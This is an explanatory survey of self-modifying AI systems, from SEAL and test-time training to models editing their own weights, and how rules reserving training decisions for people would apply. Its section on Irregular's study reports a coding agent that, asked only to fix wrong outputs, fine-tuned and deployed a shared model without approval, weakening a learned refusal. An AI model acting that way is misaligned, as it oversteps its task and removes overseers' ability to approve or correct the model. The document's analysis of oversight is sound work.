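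The human template's score also fell with more rounds of the outer loop, from 50.3 to 40.7 percent. In the archive version's best round, the two scored about the same. So part of the result may come from an outer loop that suited this model poorly. Still, these results give no evidence that a model of this size designs its own training better than a competent person does.

### Deciding when to learn and what to keep

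*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) builds SEAL into a larger system. The model first moves recent memories into more stable weights, then enters a "dreaming" phase, which uses SEAL to train it on data it generates itself. The paper reports 48.9 percent on the single-passage SQuAD test, against 46.7 for SEAL, and 80 percent on the small ARC set, against 72.5 for SEAL. The ARC set has only eight puzzles, so the difference there could easily be luck.

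Behrouz and colleagues argue that a continual learner has no clear boundary between training and testing, only waking periods, when it takes in new information, and sleeping periods, when it takes in little or none. A stage-based limit could still work because sleep begins after a set number of steps and has an end. A rule could require a test before the model wakes.

*Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) lets a model decide whether to learn at all. For each question, the model can answer directly, load an adapter it made earlier, or train a new one by one of five methods, including SEAL. Always using SEAL raised the score on questions about passages from 0.04 to 0.47, but lowered the mathematics score from 0.53 to 0.16 and the code score from 0.25 to 0.01. A model trained to choose among the options raised the overall score from 0.26 to 0.51. The test favoured adaptation, because Lu and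 Kankanhalli selected mostly questions on which some form of it helps. The original weights stay frozen throughout, so a hash of them would not change as the model adds adapters.

*Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studied systems related to SEAL in which models generate their own practice tasks and keep every resulting update. In one system, 60 of 96 updates on tasks with verified answers did not make the correct answers more likely. The paper proposes freezing each updated model, comparing it with the current one on fresh questions, and keeping it only if it does better. Across three systems, this reduced the share of kept updates that were harmful from 47–77 percent to 13–16 percent.

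The questions have to be new because the best of several candidates usually scores well partly by luck. If a developer used SEAL to make five updates, then used the same quiz both to pick the best one and to decide whether to accept it, Yang and colleagues' upper bound on the chance of accepting a useless update would be five times as high as for a single candidate tested on new questions. Their check also restores a short version of the usual sequence. A person could decide whether to promote an update, but in their system a program decides.

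### What a rule on training data would cover

On the five questions, SEAL is still far from a product. A self-edit changes an adapter, and the outer loop changes the model that writes later self-edits. During training the adapter lasts for one trial, but a developer could keep it indefinitely. The changes reached no users. The researchers' program starts each update, and a formula determines which self-edits to reinforce, without a person approving them individually. Before an update counts as a success, it is tested only on the task it was meant to help with. That test does not cover safety, and in the original method it does not cover anything the model learned earlier.

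The experiments divide the choices between people and model in different ways.

| Choice | SEAL on SQuAD | SEAL on ARC | Cheong and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source material | People | People | People | People |
| Instructions for the self-edit | People | People | Model | People |
| Training examples | Model writes them | Model picks transformations | Model writes them | A frozen SEAL model writes them |
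| Learning rate and number of passes | People | Model | Model | People |
| Layers to update | People | People | People | Model |
| Scored task and outer loop | People | People | People | People |

The table omits promotion because none of these models went into service. People would still handle promotion unless a developer automated it, as Yang and colleagues do.

A rule that reserved "training data" for people could mean that a person must choose the source material. All four experiments would comply, although in three of them the model trained mostly or entirely on text that no person had written or chosen. The rule could instead require a person to approve the text used in each update. Reviewing the 50 winning self-edits in a round of SEAL's outer loop would be feasible, but reviewing the 1,000 self-edits used in the 200-passage test would be much less so. Zweiger and colleagues also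 hope that such a model will one day write whole pretraining collections, which nobody could read in full.

Neither version would cover the learning rate or the number of passes, and Cheong and colleagues' 4.4 percent shows how much damage a bad setting can do. On ARC, it is also unclear whether the model chose any data, since it only selected ways to transform grids that people had supplied. A rule limited to self-improvement would also miss cases where one model writes training data for another. Qwen2.5-7B improved nearly as much when GPT-4.1 wrote the implications as it did under SEAL, though no model was improving itself.

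As with Cursor's reward function, reserving the scored task and the outer loop for people would be more practical than having them approve each update. They would have to choose the task carefully, because SEAL's reward counts correct answers and does not check whether the self-edit is true. If the model's notes on Arden included an invented claim that the ferry sank in 1870, and no quiz question covered it, that self-edit could still win, and the program would then train the model to write more like it.

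## Test-time training, in which weights change during a single task

SEAL's inner loop updates a model, scores the result and discards the update. Test-time training, on which SEAL builds, uses the same kind of temporary update to answer a request. The program changes the weights after the request arrives, produces the answer, and then usually restores the old weights. Ordinary training uses the same mathematical step, so a rule that reserves decisions about "training" for humans has to specify whether it covers updates made while a user waits.

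### The basic procedure

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe the method in general form. A program starts with a trained model, whose weights are θ₀, and an input. It then does the following:

1. It builds a small, temporary training set D from the input.
2. It takes a few gradient steps, which are ordinary training updates, to reduce the loss on D.
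3. It answers with the changed weights.
4. It returns to θ₀ for the next input, or keeps the change.

The second step uses the update formula from ordinary training, θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), with the loss L measured on D.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and answers w × x. A user gives two examples, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and asks for the answer to 4. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its slope at w = 1 is (1 − 3) × 1 + (2 − 6) × 2 = −10. With η = 0.1, the first step moves w to 2, and two more steps take it to 2.5 and 2.75. The model's answer has risen from 4 to 11, close to the correct 12. Unless the program then resets w to 1, the next user gets a model that has partly learned the first user's rule.

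### From photographs to grid puzzles

Test-time training is older than language models. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) traces the idea to a statistical method from the 1970s that fitted a new model to the training examples nearest each question. A model that adapts this way only has to do well on the current question, rather than on every question it might get.

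Yu Sun and colleagues applied test-time training to image classifiers in 2020, for photographs unlike those in the training data. A new photograph has no label, so such methods train the model on a second task made from the photograph itself, such as filling in a hidden part. Getting better at this task can also improve classification, because the model uses the same internal features for both.

Akyürek and colleagues applied test-time training to ARC, the grid puzzles that SEAL later used. Each puzzle comes with two to seven worked examples. Given examples A, B and C, their program made three practice puzzles, each hiding the answer to one example and showing the other two. It then flipped, rotated and recoloured the grids to produce up to 250 practice puzzles, and trained a separate adapter on them. To answer, the model solved several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and the program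 chose among the answers by vote.

Training and voting together raised the score of a model with eight billion weights from 18.3 to 47.1 percent on 400 public puzzles, with two attempts at each. The same procedure reached 53.0 percent with another team's model, and 61.9 percent when combined with a system that writes programs, slightly above the human average of 60.2 percent. On a partly secret set of puzzles, the combined system scored 47.5 percent. On a separate collection of 27 language tasks, the method raised the average score from 50.5 to 57.8 percent, but accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent.

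*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, called test-time training a dominant approach among entries built on language models. The 2024 scores are now out of date. Akyürek and colleagues themselves list OpenAI's o3 model at 82.8 percent on the same public puzzles.

### Models that update their weights as they read

In more recent designs, the model updates its weights as it reads. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each new token with every earlier token in the context window. Each new token therefore takes more computation as the text gets longer. Tandon and colleagues limit attention to the latest 8,000 tokens and have the model store information from earlier tokens in its weights.

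The text supplies its own exercises, since the model can predict each token and then see what it was. The update after token t is

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

where W is the part of the weights that may change and ℓ_t is the loss on that token. In practice, the program averages the slopes over about 1,000 tokens before each step, so a text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates. Only some of the MLP layers change, the parts of a Transformer that process each token separately and hold much of its knowledge. Tandon and colleagues update these layers in the last quarter of the network, and add a second, fixed MLP layer beside each one to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

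An ordinary model gains little from updating its weights during a task, so an outer training loop prepares it to do so. The loop lets the model update itself on each text, then adjusts the starting weights to make those updates more useful. The resulting three-billion-weight model predicted the text of books slightly better than a Transformer with full attention and processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast.

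The model stores a compressed version of the text and loses details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the model found it 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention. Training also takes 3.4 times as long as with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used in pretraining. The model also takes a gradient step on its own writing whenever it has generated enough text to fill a batch.

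Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a paper from Google, add a separate memory network and leave most of the other weights fixed. The memory's weights, M, change as follows:

S_t = μ_t S_{t−1} − η_t∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t)M_{t−1} + S_t

The slope ∇ℓ measures surprise, and is large when the memory is bad at recalling what goes with token x_t. S carries part of that surprise over to the following tokens, because the text just after a surprising event often matters too. The last rate, α, controls forgetting. If α stayed at 0.01, about 37 percent of an item's original effect would remain after 100 tokens. But the model computes all three rates from the text, so it can clear the memory when the subject changes.

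The largest Titans model had 760 million weights. One version found hidden items in 16,000 tokens of text 95 to 98 percent of the time, and the paper reports that the design works on texts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, describes the original results as hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

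In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) replace the division between fixed and changing weights with a range of update speeds. Their model has a chain of MLP blocks that update at different intervals, so one might change every 1,000 tokens and another every million. The fast blocks adapt to the current text, while the slow ones hold more lasting knowledge and can help restore what the fast ones forget. In an ordinary Transformer, the MLP blocks are not updated after the model is released.

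Behrouz and colleagues point out that what a model learns through test-time training disappears with the context, unless the design passes it on to a slower level. A developer could therefore adopt a rule that lets the fast blocks change freely but requires approval before the slowest ones change.

These methods no longer require a new kind of model. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapted Qwen3-4B, an existing model with about four billion weights, by letting one block of weights in its MLP layers change during a task. The model needed some further training but no new pretraining, and it did better on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Select-TTT* (Wu and Guo, 2026) builds on this by scaling each update according to how relevant the passage is to the user's question. The same model could therefore end up with different weights after reading the same document if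 two users asked different questions.

### Reinforcement learning on one hard problem

The updates described so far use little computation per request. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, TTT-Discover, that uses much more on a single problem. It applies reinforcement learning to a problem whose solutions a program can score on a continuous scale, such as the speed of a piece of code. TTT-Discover picks promising earlier solutions for the model to improve, scores the new attempts, and updates an adapter. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes picks a less promising solution that it has rarely tried.

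In each round, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, makes 64 attempts from each of eight starting points, or 512 in total. Over 50 rounds, that comes to 25,600 attempts. At an average of 19,000 tokens per attempt, a run involves about 490 million tokens and costs around $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward. Here one excellent solution is worth more than many good ones, so TTT-Discover weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its reward and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. With β = 2, an attempt that scores 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that scores 1. If the weights were proportional to R, it would count only twice as much.

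Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the results with the previous records and with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without any training.

| Problem | Better if | Earlier record | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
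| TriMul code on an H100 processor, microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder fishing-net contest, points | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first problem is to split a list of whole numbers into two equal halves so that the differences between their members are spread as evenly as possible. The frozen model already beat the earlier record on it, so training accounts for only part of the advance. The gain from training was much clearer for TriMul, a calculation used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But in a second code-speed contest, on a component used by DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry.

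A further TriMul experiment separated the effect of changing the weights from that of reusing earlier solutions. The best code took 1,203 microseconds with both, 2,061 with reuse alone and 5,274 with training alone. The last result was hardly better than the 5,352 microseconds achieved by a frozen model that started afresh every time. These figures come from single runs, so luck may have affected them, but the changed weights seem to have helped mainly because the model was also reusing its earlier solutions.

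Yuksekgonul and colleagues want the solution rather than the model, and write that there is "no separate deployment phase". They could delete the adapter after the run, and the faster code would still work on other computers.

### Temporary changes and saved ones

The five questions show how little separates the change from its use.

| Question | ARC adapters | Models that update as they read | TTT-Discover |
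|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | An adapter for one puzzle | Some MLP layers or a memory network | An adapter for one problem |
| How long does it last? | Until the model has answered | Usually until the text ends | It can end with the run, but the solution remains |
| Whom does it reach? | The person who asked | The person whose text it is | Anyone who uses the solution |
| Who starts and approves it? | The program starts it; nobody approves it | The program, every 1,000 tokens or so; nobody approves it | A person starts the run; the program makes 50 updates |
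| What test comes first? | None | None | None for the model; automatic checks and a score for the solution |

Cursor's model, Composer, has at least a few hours between a change and its promotion. In the first two columns here, the changed model serves its user immediately. A person could approve the update method in advance, but could not examine the changed model without making the user wait.

The change is temporary only if the program discards it. Deleting an adapter and saving it are both easy, and Lu and Kankanhalli's system, described earlier, saves adapters for later questions. Keeping the change can also improve performance. Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot that learned from its camera as it moved, and that improved much more when the researchers did not reset it. An assistant that works with the same person every day might benefit in the same way.

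### Three tests for "training"

A law could define training as any use of gradients to change a model's weights. This would cover all the methods above, including those in which a model takes 128 gradient steps while it reads a long report. If each step needed approval, such a model would be unusable. The definition would miss an agent that changes its behaviour by writing notes, and a developer who changes weights without gradients, such as by averaging two models.

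It would also be hard to apply, because a gradient step can look like ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a memory consists of one weight, w, and should link a key k to a value v. If the loss is −wkv, its slope with respect to w is −kv, and the update is

w_new = w_old + ηkv

A programmer can write this multiplication directly, without software for computing gradients. Feng and colleagues' update has the same form, with large tables of numbers in place of k and v. Linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, also has this form, though people normally regard it as part of a model's design. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) groups it with test-time training because in both, the model writes information from earlier tokens to a compact store and reads from it when processing later tokens. A narrow definition of test-time training could therefore cover one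 program but not another that produces identical numbers, and a broad one could cover models that nobody thinks of as training during use.

The amount of computing is easier to measure, and some AI laws already use it to decide which models they cover. A threshold would exempt small updates and cover a large training run. But it is unclear which updates to add together. Tandon and colleagues trained their largest model on 164 billion tokens, so reading one text of 128,000 tokens adds very little. If 1.3 million users each gave the model such a text, its copies would together process more tokens than it did in training, although each copy would have learned from only one text.

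A threshold is also a poor measure of what changed. A frozen model that makes 25,600 attempts uses much of the computing that TTT-Discover does, but its weights don't change. A very small update can also matter. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues that safety tests done before an update cannot guarantee a model's behaviour after even one gradient step. At $500 a run, TTT-Discover could produce record results while staying far below a threshold designed for pretraining.

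The third possible test is whether the change outlasts the task. This test comes closest to the purpose of a limit on release, which is to let people decide what others will depend on. It would exempt the ARC adapters and a reading model that resets after each document. It would cover Composer's checkpoints and an adapter that a developer saves and gives to the next user, however little computing went into it. If "change" included more than weights, the test would also cover an agent's saved notes.

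One weakness is that harm can happen before the reset. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that even temporary updates that use no harmful data can weaken a model's safety training. The test would also miss the code that TTT-Discover produces, because that code is not a change to the model. Someone would have to review it like any other code, regardless of what happened to the adapter that helped write it.

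The end of a task is also open to interpretation. A design that can handle two million tokens could work for 20 days at 100,000 tokens a day, and its developer could call the whole period one task. A rule would need to set a maximum duration, after which the weights had to return to a tested version. An inspector could check this by hashing the complete set of weights, including any adapter, at the start of each new task. The hash should match that of the tested version, but the inspector could not use it to tell how the model had changed halfway through the 20 days.

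## Two 2026 experiments in which models changed their own weights

In the earlier cases, software written by people calculated each change to the weights, even when a model supplied the training data. Two studies from autumn 2026 differ from those cases. In one, a model edited its own weights with ordinary code and without gradients. In the other, a coding agent used standard training tools, but nobody had asked it to train anything.

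### An editing session without gradients

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, to get better at competition mathematics by changing its own weights. The model writes code that puts new numbers directly into the weights, whereas in SEAL a model writes training data and a program then trains the model on it.

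Each session starts with a diagnosis. The model answers 256 practice problems and gets back the graded answers, with a count of those that ran out of tokens. It then works in turns. In each turn it writes a short explanation and takes one of three actions:

- run Python code, which can read a block of weights and save a changed version of it
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both
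- read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next

A session allows 200 code runs but only 20 of the other two actions, which require running the model. The Python environment disables gradients and blocks code that computes them or runs an optimiser, the software that applies training updates. The model reasons with its original weights throughout the session, and its edits affect only the version it is testing.

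The main tool is the paired test, in which the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. With n answers to each problem, the difference on problem i is

d_i = (correct answers with the edit − correct answers without it) / n

and the result is the average of d_i over all the problems. If the edited version gets five of eight answers right and the original gets three, d_i is 0.25. Both versions face the same mix of easy and hard problems, so that mix can't favour either one. The program also reports a standard error, which indicates how much the average might vary by chance.

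In the first protocol, the model used these tests alone to decide whether to submit an edit. For the second, Fan and colleagues set aside 300 practice problems that the model could neither read nor use during the session. Once the model settled on an edit, their program tested it once on 256 of these problems and showed the model the result. The model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit. This resembles Yang and colleagues' check on fresh questions, except that here the model makes the final decision.

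### Weakening one direction in the weights

Many of the edits the model tried had the form

W_new = W − αuuᵀW

where W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, u is a direction in the hidden state, and α sets the strength of the edit. The model estimated u by comparing its hidden states on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average hidden state is (1, 1) for finished answers and (4, 5) for unfinished ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

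Now suppose that W writes the output (2, 1) for some token. The amount of this output that lies along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 0.5, the edit subtracts half of that amount in the direction of u:

(2, 1) − 0.5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2)

The amount along u is now 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, half of what it was. The amount at right angles to u, in the direction (0.8, −0.6), was 1 before the edit and is still 1. The edit changes W itself, so it applies to everything the matrix writes from then on and adds no computation to later answers.

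Under the first protocol, the model submitted an edit that used α = 0.05 in two matrices of layer 8. The edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. In a later session, the model used α = 5 in layer 63. This multiplies the component along u by 1 − 5 = −4, which reverses it and makes it four times as large. In the example, the output would become (−4, −7).

Researchers were already making such edits by hand, for instance to remove a behaviour they had linked to one direction. In this experiment the model chose the behaviour, the layer, the direction and the strength.

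### What the first eight sessions produced

Fan and colleagues report all of the first eight sessions under the second protocol. The model withdrew in five and submitted an edit in three. The researchers tested each submitted edit on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers per problem.

| Session | The model's edit | Reserved test, change in points | 490 new problems, change in points |
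|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 3.0 to a bias in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Reverse one direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | No test | No test |
| 5 | Add 0.5 to a decay setting in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Subtract 0.5 from a decay setting in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Add 0.5 to a bias in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The largest gain, in session 8, came from the model adding 0.5 to a bias in every linear-attention layer, not from the direction formula. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The model's own explanation was that the change makes those layers discard earlier information faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

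The edit seems to have helped the model finish its answers more than it helped it reason. An answer still in progress after 16,384 tokens counted as wrong. The share of answers that hit this limit fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, while accuracy among finished answers stayed at about 86 percent. The improvement is still useful, because the extra finished answers were about as accurate as the rest. But with a higher limit, the original model might also have finished many of them, and the gain could be smaller.

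The reserved test was good at stopping edits that did nothing but less good at ranking the others. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 had the same score on it, yet session 1's made no clear difference on the new problems and session 8's made the largest. A developer choosing by reserved score would have picked session 2's edit. One likely reason for the weaker ranking is that, to save time, the reserved test allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, a quarter of the final budget.

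### Whether the edits build on each other

Every session started from the base weights, and session 8 used nothing from sessions 1 and 2. Each submitted edit replaced the one before it. Fan and colleagues write that the model in use "only gets better" over the eight sessions, but this does not mean that one model improved itself repeatedly. The three gains came in rising order, which would happen one time in six if the order were random. The reserved test compared each edit only with the base model, so a new edit did not have to beat the one it replaced.

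A second paper by the same group, dated two days later, does let edits accumulate. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) put the 27-billion-weight model in a simulated household, where it reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. During the "day" it carries out tasks. At "night" it studies the record, edits its weights and compares the result with the previous night's version. Each night's edits build on the weights from the night before.

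The agent's main fault was similar to the one in mathematics. In about a third of its practice steps, it was still reasoning when it reached the token limit, so it took no action. On the second night it changed one matrix along a single direction. The edit passed a test on 256 reserved tasks, and the agent kept it. On new tasks, its completion rate rose from 41.6 to 45.2 percent, and the share of steps without an action fell from 45.9 to 39.5 percent.

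That was the only edit the agent kept in four nights. Fan and colleagues call the result "multi-round, stable, continual self-improvement". The gain did last through the following nights, but the agent improved only once. The design would allow a second edit to build on the first, though this has not happened yet.

The two papers also differ on human approval. The mathematics paper ends by recommending that every such model be tested for safety as well as for the task, and confirmed by a person before use. The household paper presents the absence of human intervention as an advantage. A person would have had time to approve the edit, since the night that produced it took 7.7 hours. Approving one edit each morning would also involve far less review than approving every version in Cursor's five-hour loop.

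### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed session on an undamaged model is hard to interpret, because perhaps no edit would have helped. Fan and colleagues therefore also created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with large random numbers, after which the copy solved none of 200 test problems. They told the model only that some values in the copy were corrupted.

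The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others it examined. The model then wrote a rule that reduced every weight larger than 15 times the median to that limit, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33.0 percent of the test problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the original model. On six sets of image problems not used in the repair, accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original.

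The model had found the right matrix but changed other weights too. When the researchers applied its rule to that matrix alone, the copy solved 55.0 percent of the problems. The experiment is closer to one copy of a model repairing another than to self-repair, because an undamaged copy did the reasoning. The damaged copy could barely produce a coherent answer, so it could not have repaired itself.

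### Failures in smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. None improved itself or repaired its damaged copy.

- **2 billion:** About 90 percent of its code failed when it tried to edit itself, and it never tested anything. At one point it described itself as a text model without weights that it could edit.
- **4 billion:** It ran 17 paired tests, and the edited version solved no problems in any of them. It kept adding changes anyway and withdrew them all only at the end.
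- **9 billion:** It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no test could reveal a loss. It then submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. The largest model also withdrew its edit in its first session, and submitted one only after the researchers lowered the token limit so that it could run more tests. The household study found the same pattern across the four sizes, which makes luck less likely to explain the result.

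The failure of the 9-billion-weight model is the most relevant to a rule on approval, because that model ran under the first protocol, which had no reserved test. In the household study, a model of the same size also made a harmful or useless edit, without running any tests of its own, but the edit failed the compulsory check on reserved tasks and was rejected. An outside test can therefore protect a system from a model that is bad at judging its own changes. Accuracy depends less on that protection when the model is more capable, but neither study tested whether an edit had weakened the model's safety training.

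Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, suggests that people may one day cite the mathematics paper as a major turning point. The gains so far are modest and mostly come from fixing one obvious fault. Still, a model that anyone can download found that fault and reduced it in a few hours on a single processor.

### A coding agent that retrained its own model

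Fan and colleagues told their model to edit its weights, but the coding agent in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* had no such instruction. Irregular, a company that studies AI security, published the paper in September 2026. It built a system of a kind that organisations can run on their own computers, using one open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download) in two roles. One instance powered the coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded their weights from the same checkpoint.

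The application turned plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, if a user asked it to add a column that subtracts 1.09 from each rating, it should return the corresponding kelp command. At the start it scored 0 percent on a held-out set of such requests, so any later correct answers would have to come from something the agent had done.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. In this instruction, Irregular did not mention training, changing weights or deploying a model. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation and training tools, the weights, and the deployment path used to put new versions into service.

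The agent traced the wrong answers to the shared model, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version. This was a reasonable engineering repair, since fine-tuning on examples is a standard way to teach a model a language it has never seen. But the new weights served every user of the application, and the next instance of the coding agent would also run on them.

How often agents chose fine-tuning depended on the model and its environment. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to weights and training tools. They were less likely to propose it when there was a clear way to fix the application itself, which might be as simple as adding a description of kelp to its prompt. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it, and Irregular's executive summary gives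 no figures for either step. The experiment shows that an ordinary request can lead to a new model, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in real companies.

The effects can go well beyond the original fault. Irregular also showed that an updated model could retain sensitive information and lose a learned refusal, and that these changes reached every service and agent that used the model.

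### Lasting changes that don't look like training

The five questions bring out how differently the three systems reached a lasting change.

| Question | Mathematics sessions | Household agent | Irregular's coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | A few matrices, or a bias in many layers | One matrix | The shared model's weights, through fine-tuning |
| How long does it last? | Until another edit replaces it | It carries over to later nights | Until someone replaces the model again |
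| Whom does it reach? | Only the researchers | Only the researchers | In the test system, all users of the application and later instances of the agent |
| Who starts and approves it? | Researchers start the session; the model submits or withdraws the edit | The loop starts each night; an edit must pass the reserved test | A person asks for a repair; the agent starts the training, and nobody approves the new model |
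| What test comes first? | Paired tests and a reserved test of mathematics | Paired tests and a reserved test of household tasks | Whatever the agent runs with its evaluation tools |

The first two columns show a problem for any rule that defines training by its method. Session 8 permanently changed a model's behaviour without computing a gradient, so a definition based on gradients would not cover it. A threshold of computing power high enough to exempt ordinary use would not cover it either, because a session mostly consists of the model answering questions. Software that monitored a data centre for training jobs would detect a model answering questions and some short scripts running on an ordinary processor.

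A rule based on whether the change lasts would cover these edits, and an inspector could detect them by comparing hashes. They are also easier to read than the changes made by ordinary training. A person can read all the code for session 8, which adds 0.5 to one bias in each of 48 layers, whereas an update to Composer changes all its weights by amounts that nobody could usefully read. But a reviewer would have to test the model to find out that the session 8 edit raises accuracy by 6.6 points, or whether the model would still refuse a dangerous request.

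The Beijing statement bans unapproved self-improvement by any method, so it could apply here. The researchers approved each mathematics session by starting it, but no person helped design the three submitted edits, and the model made the final decision on each.

### Permission for each step and permission for the result

Irregular's agent used familiar training methods, so a definition of training would cover what it did. Limiting its permissions is harder, because an operator could have a good reason to grant each kind of access. The agent might need the weights to start the application, the evaluation tools to check its repairs, the training tools to run jobs that people request, and the deployment path to release corrected code. Together, these permissions were enough to create a new model and put it into service.

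Most computer systems control access one action at a time, checking whether an account may read a file or start a program. Each check in this case could give the right answer, but none tested whether the organisation wanted a different model. Someone reviewing a log of the agent's work might find a series of permitted actions and no broken rule.

The operator arguably did authorise the change, since the request specified a result and left the method open, and the agent had the tools for this method. A human engineer with the same instruction and access might also have fine-tuned the model, but an experienced one would probably have asked first, because other services depended on it. The operator had asked for correct kelp queries and could not have agreed to the fine-tuned model's other changes in behaviour, because that model did not exist yet.

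Explicit permission to fine-tune would make the training legitimate, but it would not mean that the new model was approved. Irregular therefore recommends separate controls on whether changing the model is within the scope of the task and on how the new model is evaluated and approved.

Most stage-based limits apply to the company that develops a model, which can test it and file its hash before release. Here the developer had already released the weights, and the new version appeared later, inside another organisation, as a by-product of software maintenance. That organisation might not consider itself an AI developer. It could detect the change by checking the hash of the model it was serving, but only if it had recorded the original hash and had a reason to check.

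## Agents that rewrite their notes, tools and code while the weights stay fixed

An agent can also learn without changing its model. It keeps what it has learned in its scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around the model) or in files that the scaffold loads. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, write the update as

c_{t+1} = f(c_t, H_t)

where c_t is the scaffold at step t, with everything saved in it, H_t is the record of tasks and results so far, and f is the update rule. The weights don't appear because they never change. But the agent's behaviour depends on both the weights and c, so it can go on changing for as long as c does.

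### Four ways to keep a lesson

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, test whether agents improve with experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars, which the agent has to discover for itself. It could then keep the lesson in several ways:

- save a note about the prices
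- write a skill, a reusable procedure for answering price questions
- edit its prompt so that every session starts with an instruction to check units
- change the code of its query tool so that it converts cents to dollars

*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a line of research that treats skill documents as the trainable part of an agent with frozen weights. One system from this research combines the records of many attempts into a single document.

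Deciding what to keep is difficult. Across the six areas that Asawa and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25.4 percent of the possible improvement when it kept its whole history in the context window, but only 18.2 percent when it used a notepad instead.

An agent can still forget when its model's weights are frozen. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 50 requests with missing details, where it needed to ask for them, and then 50 complete requests, where unnecessary questions counted against it. A method called GEPA rewrote the agent's prompt as it worked. Accuracy on the incomplete requests rose by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second batch.

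### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with two simple tools. In each of 80 rounds, a program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads its test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Keeping lower-scoring agents helped, because two of the final agent's ancestors scored below their parents.

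The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, SWE-bench Verified no longer reliably separated the leading coding systems.

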